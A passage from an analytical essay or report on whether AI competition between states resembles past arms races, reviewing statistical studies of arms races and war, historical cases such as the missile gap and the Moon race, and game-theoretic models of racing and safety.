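Wallace counted pairs of states, so a war between three allies and three others counted as nine cases. If every pair had been arming, that one war was recorded as nine separate confirmations that arms races end in war. Most of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, counted this way. One of the pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the Second World War had begun.

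Unlike Wallace, Diehl did not split wars into pairs of states. Both tables contain 73 disputes that ended without war, but Wallace's has 26 wars and Diehl's has 13. The splitting explains only part of the difference between their results. Wallace found only 3 wars that no arms race preceded, and Diehl found 10. If Diehl's wars were all on Wallace's list, at least seven of them must have followed an arms race by Wallace's measure but not by Diehl's. Diehl required both states' average growth to pass a threshold, while Wallace's index can be high when only one state is arming. Nobody could check Wallace's scores directly, because he never released the measure and others could not reproduce it.

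The length of the period also affects the result. Mike Horn, another critic, also required both sides to pass a threshold. *Literature Review* (2011) quotes the political scientist James Morrow as reporting that at most 9 of 15 six-year arms races in Horn's data (60 per cent) and 6 of 13 twelve-year ones (46 per cent) ended in war. Diehl's figure, from the same starting data, was 25 per cent.

Sample removed the disputed pairs to test whether the world wars created the whole relationship, and the findings hardly changed. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant with every measure and every list of disputes that Sample tried.

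Sample also counted wars that began within five years of a dispute. The Munich crisis of 1938, for example, ended without war, but Britain and Germany were fighting within a year. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without a war were between states that fought each other within those five years. This suggests that arms races are more dangerous, but only if researchers allow the same five years for disputes without a build-up, since hostile states often fight later whether or not they have been arming.

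All four counts start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that never produced one, and none of these choices fixes that. Suppose 100 build-ups lead to 20 serious disputes and 5 wars. War then follows 25 per cent of the disputes but only 5 per cent of the build-ups. If arming deters some states from starting a dispute, the counts miss that benefit. They can show whether a build-up makes a crisis more dangerous, but they can't establish the broader claim that arms races lead to war.

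In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) avoid this problem by studying military spending and armed conflict across countries over 75 years. They found that increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly in the long run. Their result doesn't contradict Sample's. Many countries raise spending when no rival is doing the same, and a build-up by one state may deter an attack even if build-ups by two rivals make their next crisis worse.

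### How many cases a test needs

The newest data suggest that war follows about 21 per cent of disputes after a build-up and 8 per cent of others. A researcher who wanted to detect a difference of that size could work out in advance how many disputes to collect. By convention, the test should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. Those two standards put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the usual formula for comparing two proportions. The average of the two rates is 0.145, so the number of disputes needed in each group is

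[1.96 × √(2 × 0.145 × 0.855) + 0.84 × √(0.21 × 0.79 + 0.08 × 0.92)]² ÷ (0.21 − 0.08)²

The part in square brackets is 0.976 + 0.411 = 1.387. Its square is 1.924, and dividing that by 0.0169 gives about 114. The researcher therefore needs 114 disputes that follow a build-up and 114 that don't, and would expect about 24 wars in the first group and 9 in the second.

Diehl's study covered 12 disputes that followed a build-up and 74 that did not. If the true rates of war were 21 and 8 per cent, a study of that size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Diehl's failure to find a relationship is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The rate of war that Diehl found after a build-up, 25 per cent, is almost the same as Sample's 26 per cent, but Sample had enough disputes to distinguish that rate from the rate without a build-up.

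Adding disputes without a build-up is easy but helps only up to a point, because even with an unlimited number of them, the researcher would still need about 45 disputes that followed a build-up. The formula also assumes that the disputes are independent, but many are not, because the same hostile states quarrel repeatedly. The newer data include seven confrontations between the United States and Cuba from 1960 to 1986, which provide less evidence than seven confrontations between different pairs of states would.

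If the United States and China had one serious dispute every year, it would take more than a century to collect 114 disputes. A researcher would need only about five in each group if the effect were as large as the one Wallace reported, but the later studies give no reason to expect an effect that large. So nobody will be able to run this test on AI races for the foreseeable future.

### A correlation without a cause

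Two states that claim the same territory are more likely to arm and more likely to fight, so wars could follow build-ups more often even if the weapons made no difference. Suppose that 30 per cent of disputes between bitter rivals become wars, and 5 per cent of disputes between milder rivals, whether or not the states have been arming. If bitter rivals account for 64 per cent of disputes after a build-up and 12 per cent of other disputes, war will follow 21 per cent of disputes after a build-up and 8 per cent of other disputes. These rates match the newer data, even though arming has no effect in this example.

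Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, made this objection to Sample's conclusion. They asked for tests that could tell whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, or merely accompany it. Such tests would have to consider several possible causes at once, follow states over longer periods, include minor powers and rely less on military spending. Researchers have since more or less agreed that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of hostility.

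Whether arms races cause war matters for policy. Wallace's more cautious conclusion was that an arms race is at least an early warning of war. That could be true even if arms races don't cause war, but then a treaty limiting weapons would remove the warning without resolving the underlying dispute.

Morrow (1989) argues in *A Twist of Truth* that some arms races end in war because they produce swings in military superiority, and a state that is temporarily ahead has a reason to fight before its advantage disappears. If that is right, two states that arm quickly but evenly are in less danger of war than two that take turns in the lead. The argument applies to AI if a new model can quickly give one side a military advantage that the other will soon match, but much less if armies take years to put new software to use.

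There are also reasons to think AI competition would be less dangerous than the average case in these counts. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in a 1958 essay (reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race*, 1987) that races to build more weapons are more likely to end in war than races to build better ones, and AI competition is mostly about quality. Most of the major-power disputes in the early studies also took place before nuclear weapons existed, and Sample later found some evidence that nuclear weapons may make arms races less dangerous. That evidence would not be reassuring if AI could be used to disarm a nuclear power.

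The statistical record therefore gives a modest reason to worry more about a crisis if two rivals have been building up their armed forces. It provides little evidence about theories in which private companies build most of the technology and the main danger is losing control of a machine. People who hold those theories argue from single cases.

### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following summer, Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. The United States and Britain feared that Germany was ahead, and many scientists joined the Manhattan Project for that reason.

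Germany had largely dropped out of the race to build a bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that made this clear, but the Manhattan Project went on as fast as before. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left it soon afterwards because the German threat had gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test.

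The case shows that a state can race hard against a rival that isn't racing, as critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the United States may be doing now. It also shows how a programme can outlast its original purpose. By late 1944 the Americans had spent most of the money, were still at war with Japan and were beginning to think about the Soviet Union. If the United States began a crash programme for AGI out of fear of China, evidence that China had other priorities might not stop it.

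The original fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable. In 1939 Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, a supply of uranium and an obvious motive. The mistake was to keep the estimate for years after the facts had changed, and wartime secrecy made this mistake hard to avoid.

The years after the Second World War help in judging the theory of decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but its monopoly did not bring it lasting dominance. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Advocates of a race to superintelligence can fairly reply that they expect AI to improve itself, which atomic bombs could not do. The case therefore refutes the general idea that the first state to get a revolutionary weapon will dominate the rest, but not the specific argument about AI.

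The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer test of part of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a victorious America offers China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control while it still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the offer because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China might respond differently to an offer about AI, but in 1946 even a monopoly did not persuade the weaker side to sign.

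Hatz also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how well the Manhattan Project kept its secrets. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would remain close behind. That would leave the leader little time for the safety work it is supposed to do with its head start.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The following year American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had let a "missile gap" open up.

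American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers, and the true number was even lower. The United States was ahead, but Kennedy's government kept building and eventually settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built far more missiles of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

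This episode gives some support to several theories of AI competition. The American build-up, which began from a false estimate, gave Soviet leaders a real reason to fear for their security, as in a security dilemma. Politicians and the US Air Force gained from the high estimates, as the theory about firms and domestic politics would predict. The Air Force's estimates were also higher than those of the other armed services. This is better evidence than a list of those who gained, because it shows that an organisation with an interest read the same intelligence differently from others.

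Soviet behaviour fits the domestic theory less well. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", so the American belief in a missile gap came partly from Soviet claims. Khrushchev's bluff protected a weak force for a few years, but it helped bring about the American build-up that left him further behind.

Satellite photographs corrected the exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles behind the "missile gap". Missiles are large and need fixed launch sites, so the photographs could settle an argument that years of reading Soviet speeches had not. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their images can't show how good the models inside are. An exaggerated estimate of a rival's AI could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

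### The race to the Moon

Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win". A landing on the Moon had little military value. In 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA privately, "I'm not that interested in space", and said the money was being spent to beat the Soviet Union. By 1966 NASA was receiving more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

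The Soviet government approved a programme to land people on the Moon in August 1964, three years after Kennedy announced the American one, and abandoned it after its giant rocket failed in all four launches. It denied that it was trying to land anyone there, and after the American landing in 1969 some people in the West concluded that there had never been a race. In 1989 Soviet officials admitted that there had been one. However, the American programme may have created the race by giving the Soviet Union something to beat.

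Hatz reports that the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart uses this case to show how prestige drives technological competition, and suggests that it may play a similar part between the United States and China. None of the five main theories gives prestige much of a role. A state that wants prestige needs an audience, so it will prefer visible achievements and announce them at once. The United States televised the Apollo missions, for example. A state that expects an invention to give it a decisive advantage has reason to hide it, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A government that publicised its country's AI models and let foreigners download them would be acting more like a state seeking prestige than one expecting decisive advantage, though it might also want customers.

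A prestige race can also end when somebody wins. The United States cancelled its last planned Moon landings and has not landed anyone there since 1972. If governments mainly want to be seen to reach AGI first, they might reduce their efforts once one of them is widely thought to have done so. Someone who sees AGI as a means of military dominance would not expect that reduction.

The space race is also better evidence than the Osprey about whether rivalry between states makes people take risks with safety. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test. Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of a new spacecraft failed, after uncrewed test flights had gone badly. Both programmes were working to tight schedules, largely because of the rivalry, and this made an accident more likely. But after the fire NASA flew no astronauts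 for more than twenty months while it redesigned the spacecraft, even though it still expected to have to beat the Soviet Union. It is unclear whether AI developers would get a warning that is so visible and does such limited damage.

NASA's change of plan for Apollo 8 in 1968 shows what a reaction to a rival looks like. The mission was to be a test near Earth, but NASA made it a flight around the Moon. The lunar lander was late, which was a good reason by itself to change the plan, but American intelligence had also reported that the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. Even with the archives open, it is hard to say how much of the decision was due to Soviet competition.

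### Ding's industrial revolutions

Ding's evidence for the adoption theory comes from three periods in which new technology changed which economies were strongest. Ding found that how widely each country spread a general-purpose technology explained these changes better than its dominance of the newest industries, the explanation many scholars had given.

In explaining Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution, Ding emphasises the spread of machinery across many trades, while the usual account gives cotton mills a central place. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics and engineers who could build, adapt and repair machines.

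The late nineteenth century is a harder test, because the two explanations predict different leaders. Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American engineering schools and professional societies encouraged by training many ordinary engineers and agreeing on standards for things like screw threads.

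Japan did not overtake the United States, although many Americans expected it to in the 1980s, when Japan led in consumer electronics and made about half of the world's semiconductors. American firms put computers to use across the economy, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers than Japan's did. An analyst in 1988 who looked only at chip market shares would have picked the wrong country, and ranking countries today by their best AI models could mislead in the same way.

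Germany and Japan are the most informative cases, because the adoption theory explains them and a rival explanation does not. But with only three cases, other explanations remain possible. The United States also had a larger domestic market and more natural resources than Germany. Japan's property and share prices collapsed around 1990, and its working-age population soon began to shrink. Ding also chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, as every historian must.

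The Soviet Union is evidence against using Ding's account to predict military power in the short run. It was poor at spreading computers through its economy, but it matched the United States in nuclear weapons for two decades by concentrating its best engineers on them. It eventually collapsed, in large part because of economic weakness, which fits Ding's prediction about the long run, but it was a dangerous rival in the meantime.

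The three transitions also depended on teaching people to use new machines. If AI systems do much of the engineers' work, a country might need fewer trained people to spread AI, and the history would be a poorer guide.

### Testing an analogy

Someone who says that AI is like the missile gap is claiming that the causes of the earlier outcome are present again. One can test this claim by listing those causes, checking whether each applies to AI, and then looking for cases with similar causes but a different outcome. It is best to make the list before deciding which outcome one would like.

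Take the argument that Americans are exaggerating China's AI now as they exaggerated Soviet missiles then.

| What produced the missile gap | Whether it applies to AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Americans could not see what the Soviet Union had | Partly. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not unreleased or military ones |
| Soviet leaders boasted of weapons they did not have | Mostly no. Chinese government plans barely mention AGI |
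| American politicians and organisations gained from high estimates | Yes. Some AI companies have used talk of a Chinese threat in the same way |
| No reliable count existed until satellites provided one | Partly. Satellites can find data centres but can't measure what the models can do |

Only one of the four clearly applies. The analogy justifies asking where an alarming estimate came from, but is too weak to show that the estimate is wrong.

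Other cases point the opposite way. In September 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it had already tested one three weeks earlier. In the 1970s the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built up the world's largest programme to make them. Western governments did not learn its true scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so only one side was racing.

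In these cases Americans overestimated a rival when it boasted and underestimated it when it was hiding something. China's government says little about AGI, so if it did have a secret programme, the bomb of 1949 would be a better analogy than the missile gap. The cases show that governments don't always exaggerate their rivals, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a large AI programme is harder to hide than a biological laboratory.

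The causes of a past arms race may be in dispute. People often cite the build-up before 1914 as a security dilemma, in which frightened states armed against each other until a crisis set off a war that few of them wanted. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers also armed to intimidate their rivals, and treated the arms race as a tool of policy. If so, the lesson for AI changes, because Scharre's advice to reassure a rival works best when the rival is arming out of fear, and could do harm when it is arming to get its way.

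How close an analogy has to be depends on its use. Hatz points out that analogies with nuclear history can supply concepts, warnings and bold ideas even though AI is a very different technology, and that the differences can themselves be instructive. A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. The case of the German atomic bomb project shows that a government can start a crash programme against a rival that has given up. To say how likely that is with AI, an analyst would need to know how often governments have feared a rival's programme and how often they were right. Nobody has compiled that list, and famous cases are a biased substitute, because people remember the alarms that led to an atomic bomb or a Moon landing and forget the ones that led to nothing.

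## Using formal models of a race

There are too few historical cases to say how often a state's fear of a rival's AI would lead to a race, or how often a race would lead to disaster. Without relying on such cases, a modeler can state what each government can do and how much it values each outcome, then work out what each government would do if it always chose its best option. The result is a claim about what would happen if those assumptions held.

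A formal model is useful even without data. One consistent example in which winning is valuable and both states hold back refutes the claim that two states must race because winning is so valuable. A model can also identify which of several disputed numbers most affects the result, but it can't establish that the United States and China have the preferences it assumes.

### A game between two states

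Suppose that two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to build a powerful AI or hold back. V is the gain from leading, L is the loss if the rival leads, and D is the cost to each state of a disaster. The chance of a disaster is p if both race and q if only one does. Two states that both race are equally likely to lead. Each state's payoffs are:

- both hold back: 0
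- it races alone: V − qD
- it holds back while its rival races: −L − qD
- both race: (V − L)/2 − pD

If the rival holds back, racing is better when V > qD. If the rival races, racing is better when (V + L)/2 > (p − q)D. Racing is rational regardless of what the rival does only if both inequalities hold. "Rational" here means only that the choice serves the state's own goals.

Let V and L be 10 and D be 100. Racing then pays against a restrained rival if q is below 0.1, and against a racing rival if p − q is below 0.1. Modest changes in the risks produce three different games:

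| Risks | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0.05 | 5 | 0 | −10 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.05 | 5 | 0 | −30 | −15 | Chicken |
| p = 0.2, q = 0.15 | −5 | 0 | −20 | −25 | Stag hunt |

**The prisoner's dilemma** takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by betraying the other. Here each state gains by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −10, although each would get 0 if both held back. A treaty needs penalties, because each state would gain by breaking a promise to hold back. With these numbers, any penalty for racing greater than 5 makes holding back the better choice in every case. Inspections without penalties would fail, because a state that learned its rival was holding back would still gain 5 by racing.

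**Chicken** is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In this game, a second racer raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 30 per cent, so a state does best to race only if its rival holds back. Each government would like to commit to racing first, perhaps by signing contracts it can't cancel, so that the other gives way. If both commit at once, they get the worst result in the table. A sensible policy would keep a state's decisions reversible and reduce what its rival loses by giving way, for example by promising it a share of the benefits.

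In the **stag hunt**, hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Even one racer now brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster, so neither state wants to race alone. But each would race if it expected the other to, because −20 is better than −25. An agreement needs no penalties in this game, but each side has to be confident the other is keeping it, so inspections are much more useful. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 per cent likely to race. If L were 20 instead of 10, that limit would fall to about 33 per cent. Fear of losing makes doubt about the rival more dangerous, but it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because L doesn't affect whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint.

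The same policy can therefore work in one game and fail in another. A government that announces an unstoppable AI programme might make its rival give way in chicken. In a stag hunt, the same announcement would make the rival race too, and in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would have raced anyway.

The type of game depends on the numbers chosen. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.15, each state should hold back whatever the other does. If leading is worth 30, losing is worth 0 and p is 0.1, each state expects to gain 5 from a mutual race, so neither would want a treaty.

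The two governments may also disagree about the risks. Suppose American officials believe the numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and Chinese officials believe those for the stag hunt. The United States will race whatever China does. If China understands this, it will race too, even though it would have held back if the United States had. Convincing only one government of the danger may therefore not prevent a race.

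### When one racer brings the whole risk

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it gets A, and the other gets the smaller amount B. Each country can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by doing less to reduce the risks. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. Both countries lose c whether one or both of them accelerate, so the model assumes that a second country accelerating adds nothing to the danger.

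A country that accelerates when its rival doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the loss c, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 50 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is c = 10. Chicken can't arise, because a country whose rival is accelerating already bears c and adds no further risk by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second country accelerating made things worse.

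They also consider a race over many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Suppose that each country keeps to one policy until then, and would gain a net 10 from accelerating alone when AGI arrived. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it gives each country about 1.1 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to give each country 10 more per round. An agreement would therefore become harder to keep as AGI came closer. It is unclear why slower development would bring a greater benefit before AGI arrives, since a company with a better model usually sells more.

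Repeating the game can help countries cooperate if they can detect cheating and punish it by accelerating permanently. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. In Root's basic game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game or adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentives to compete. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and misalignment.

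*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, also assumes that a single racer creates the full risk of disaster. If winning has a value of W, losing −W and disaster −D, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is 10 per cent. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". By this formula, the limit reaches 50 per cent only if disaster is no worse than losing to the rival.

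### How much safety a racer gives up

A developer can also race while taking some precautions. Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

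Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams are less careful when there are more of them (higher n), when they dislike each other more (higher e), and when skill matters less relative to risk-taking (lower μ).

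If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
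| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, while a leader that knows only that it is very capable can be careful. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

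This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state whose score is k wins against a rival whose score is j with probability

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mj))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning if m is 6 and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a state less in a close race, and public knowledge still tells a state that is far behind to give up.

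Openness would then be safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and secrecy safer near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were working fast and in secret. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, and that could explain the haste and secrecy equally well.

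Their other cases are no stronger as tests. They match each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge to one episode. The missile gap, for example, represents a state that wrongly believes it is far behind. They show that the United States built many missiles, but the model is about how careful a state is, which the number of missiles doesn't measure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, both states spend less on safety, because each funds its own safety work but shares the benefit with the other. This version probably fits AI better, since a laboratory that comes second may still release its system.

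### Close races and safer technology

In Armstrong's model, when every team can see the others' capabilities, the race is most dangerous when the top two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a race between equals can be safer than one in which one state is behind. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is again enmity. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology safely.

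A state that is behind can compete only by using its most capable technology, which it barely understands. If it hates losing and its crude version has a fair chance of working, it takes the risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. A state that is hopelessly behind doesn't take the risk either, so the most dangerous laggard is one that still has a chance. The two models give different results because knowledge makes a technology safer in this one but only helps a team win in Armstrong's.

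Making the technology safer can also increase the total risk. In an example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above 17 per cent the laggard waits, and above about 20 per cent the leader waits too. If safety research cut the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 per cent, both states would start deploying a technology they had been avoiding, and a disaster would become more likely overall. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states may already be deploying the technology.

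*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of a bargain in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology. When the prize is large, the bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

### Arguments that self-interest favours restraint

Two recent papers argue that a selfish state could prefer not to race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from advocates' own beliefs that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader could avoid an attack if spies let the rival keep pace, but it would then lose its lead. An AI able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control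 of it, and the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. In the stag hunt worked out above, the threshold was 50 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the payoffs, which they chose for illustration and did not measure.

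They also claim that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That condition is too weak. In the worked game, a 5 per cent chance of disaster, which is not negligible, still gave a prisoner's dilemma because qD was smaller than V. Their argument is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence to decide everything and ignores the danger of building it. But someone who thinks a large lead would make the project safe can accept their assumptions about military advantage and still want to race.

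*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be for a pause to be worthwhile. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In the model, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, so the safety of racing, s, is 0.85. A state that pauses has no chance of causing one. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the harm from a disaster, measured against a safe win worth 1. P is a state's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. B represents the speed gained by racing, and equals (1 − s) divided by a measure of uncertainty about the technology.

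If the rival pauses, a state should pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If the rival races, it should pause when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

where e is 2.718 again. For evenly matched states with W = 1 and B = 1.5, these limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between the limits they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other does. Someone who thinks that a disaster could mean human extinction would easily pass both limits.

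The results change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader should then pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard should race even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it resembles the case of the dangerous laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A treaty that relied on trust alone would fail because the laggard would do better by racing while the leader paused.

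The limit of 1.6 is much lower than in the worked game, where, at the same 15 per cent risk, the loss from a disaster would have to be 6.7 times the gain from leading before a state preferred mutual restraint. One reason is that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one of two pausing states still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk, so each keeps its chance of winning. A real moratorium might mean that nobody gets superintelligence for decades, or that the risk never falls to zero. Either would make pausing less attractive.

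They argue that the perceived cost of disaster is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Much of this is evidence about Western experts and the American public, who don't decide whether China races. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The trend is less clear than they suggest among the people who would have to agree to a pause.

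### Which numbers anyone could estimate

The choice between a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a stag hunt depends on q and on p − q, but surveys of experts usually ask about the overall chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. To estimate the quantities that matter for the choice of game, researchers could ask forecasters how likely a disaster is if one state races and how likely it is if two do. The answers would still be guesses, but even rough ones would help to decide whether chicken is a realistic possibility.

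The time saved by cutting safety work is easier to measure, at least for anyone with access to companies' testing records. If a full set of tests takes six weeks, skipping it gains little for a leader who is eight months ahead, but could decide who is first when rivals are six weeks apart. Many of the models assume how much time is saved.

Researchers can also estimate the capability gap, at least for released models. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, present a diagram of inputs that a model of national AI power could use, including chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, but they have not yet turned it into a simulation. Decisiveness is harder to estimate, but one rough approach would be to check how often the laboratory with the most computing power was first to reach a new level of performance. If it usually was, small leads probably matter a lot.

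V, L and D describe what a government values, so no instrument can measure them. An analyst can try a range of numbers for each and see whether the recommended policy changes. The exact numbers matter little if a treaty with inspections works across the whole range, but advice that changes when D goes from 90 to 110 is unreliable.

### States that are not single actors

A common objection is that states don't choose as one rational person would. Officials compete with each other, elections change governments, and companies build most of the AI. Roussel and colleagues accept this and describe "nested games" within each country. For example, a party trying to keep the presidency may favour short-term policies that are bad for the country in the long run. They reply that every added complication makes a model harder to understand and may limit where it applies. A simple model can still show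 what would be in a country's interest, which is the question they set out to answer.

That reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that restraint is always irrational, but it is weaker as a way to predict what governments will do. Suppose the two countries are in the stag hunt above, but each leader expects to leave office before half of the possible harm arrives and so counts D as 50 instead of 100. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 2.5 to each leader, more than the 0 from mutual restraint. The leaders are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma even though their countries are in a stag hunt, and a treaty without penalties would fail.

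Modellers can put such politics into the payoffs only if a government can make its country hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume that it can, and leave out what individual companies do. Modellers can instead treat companies as players, and the teams in Armstrong's model could be companies. According to a working paper described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could make private competitors more cautious. If the main racers are five companies in two countries, a treaty between the governments would reduce the number of racers only if each government could control its own companies.

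## Using simulation games and survey experiments

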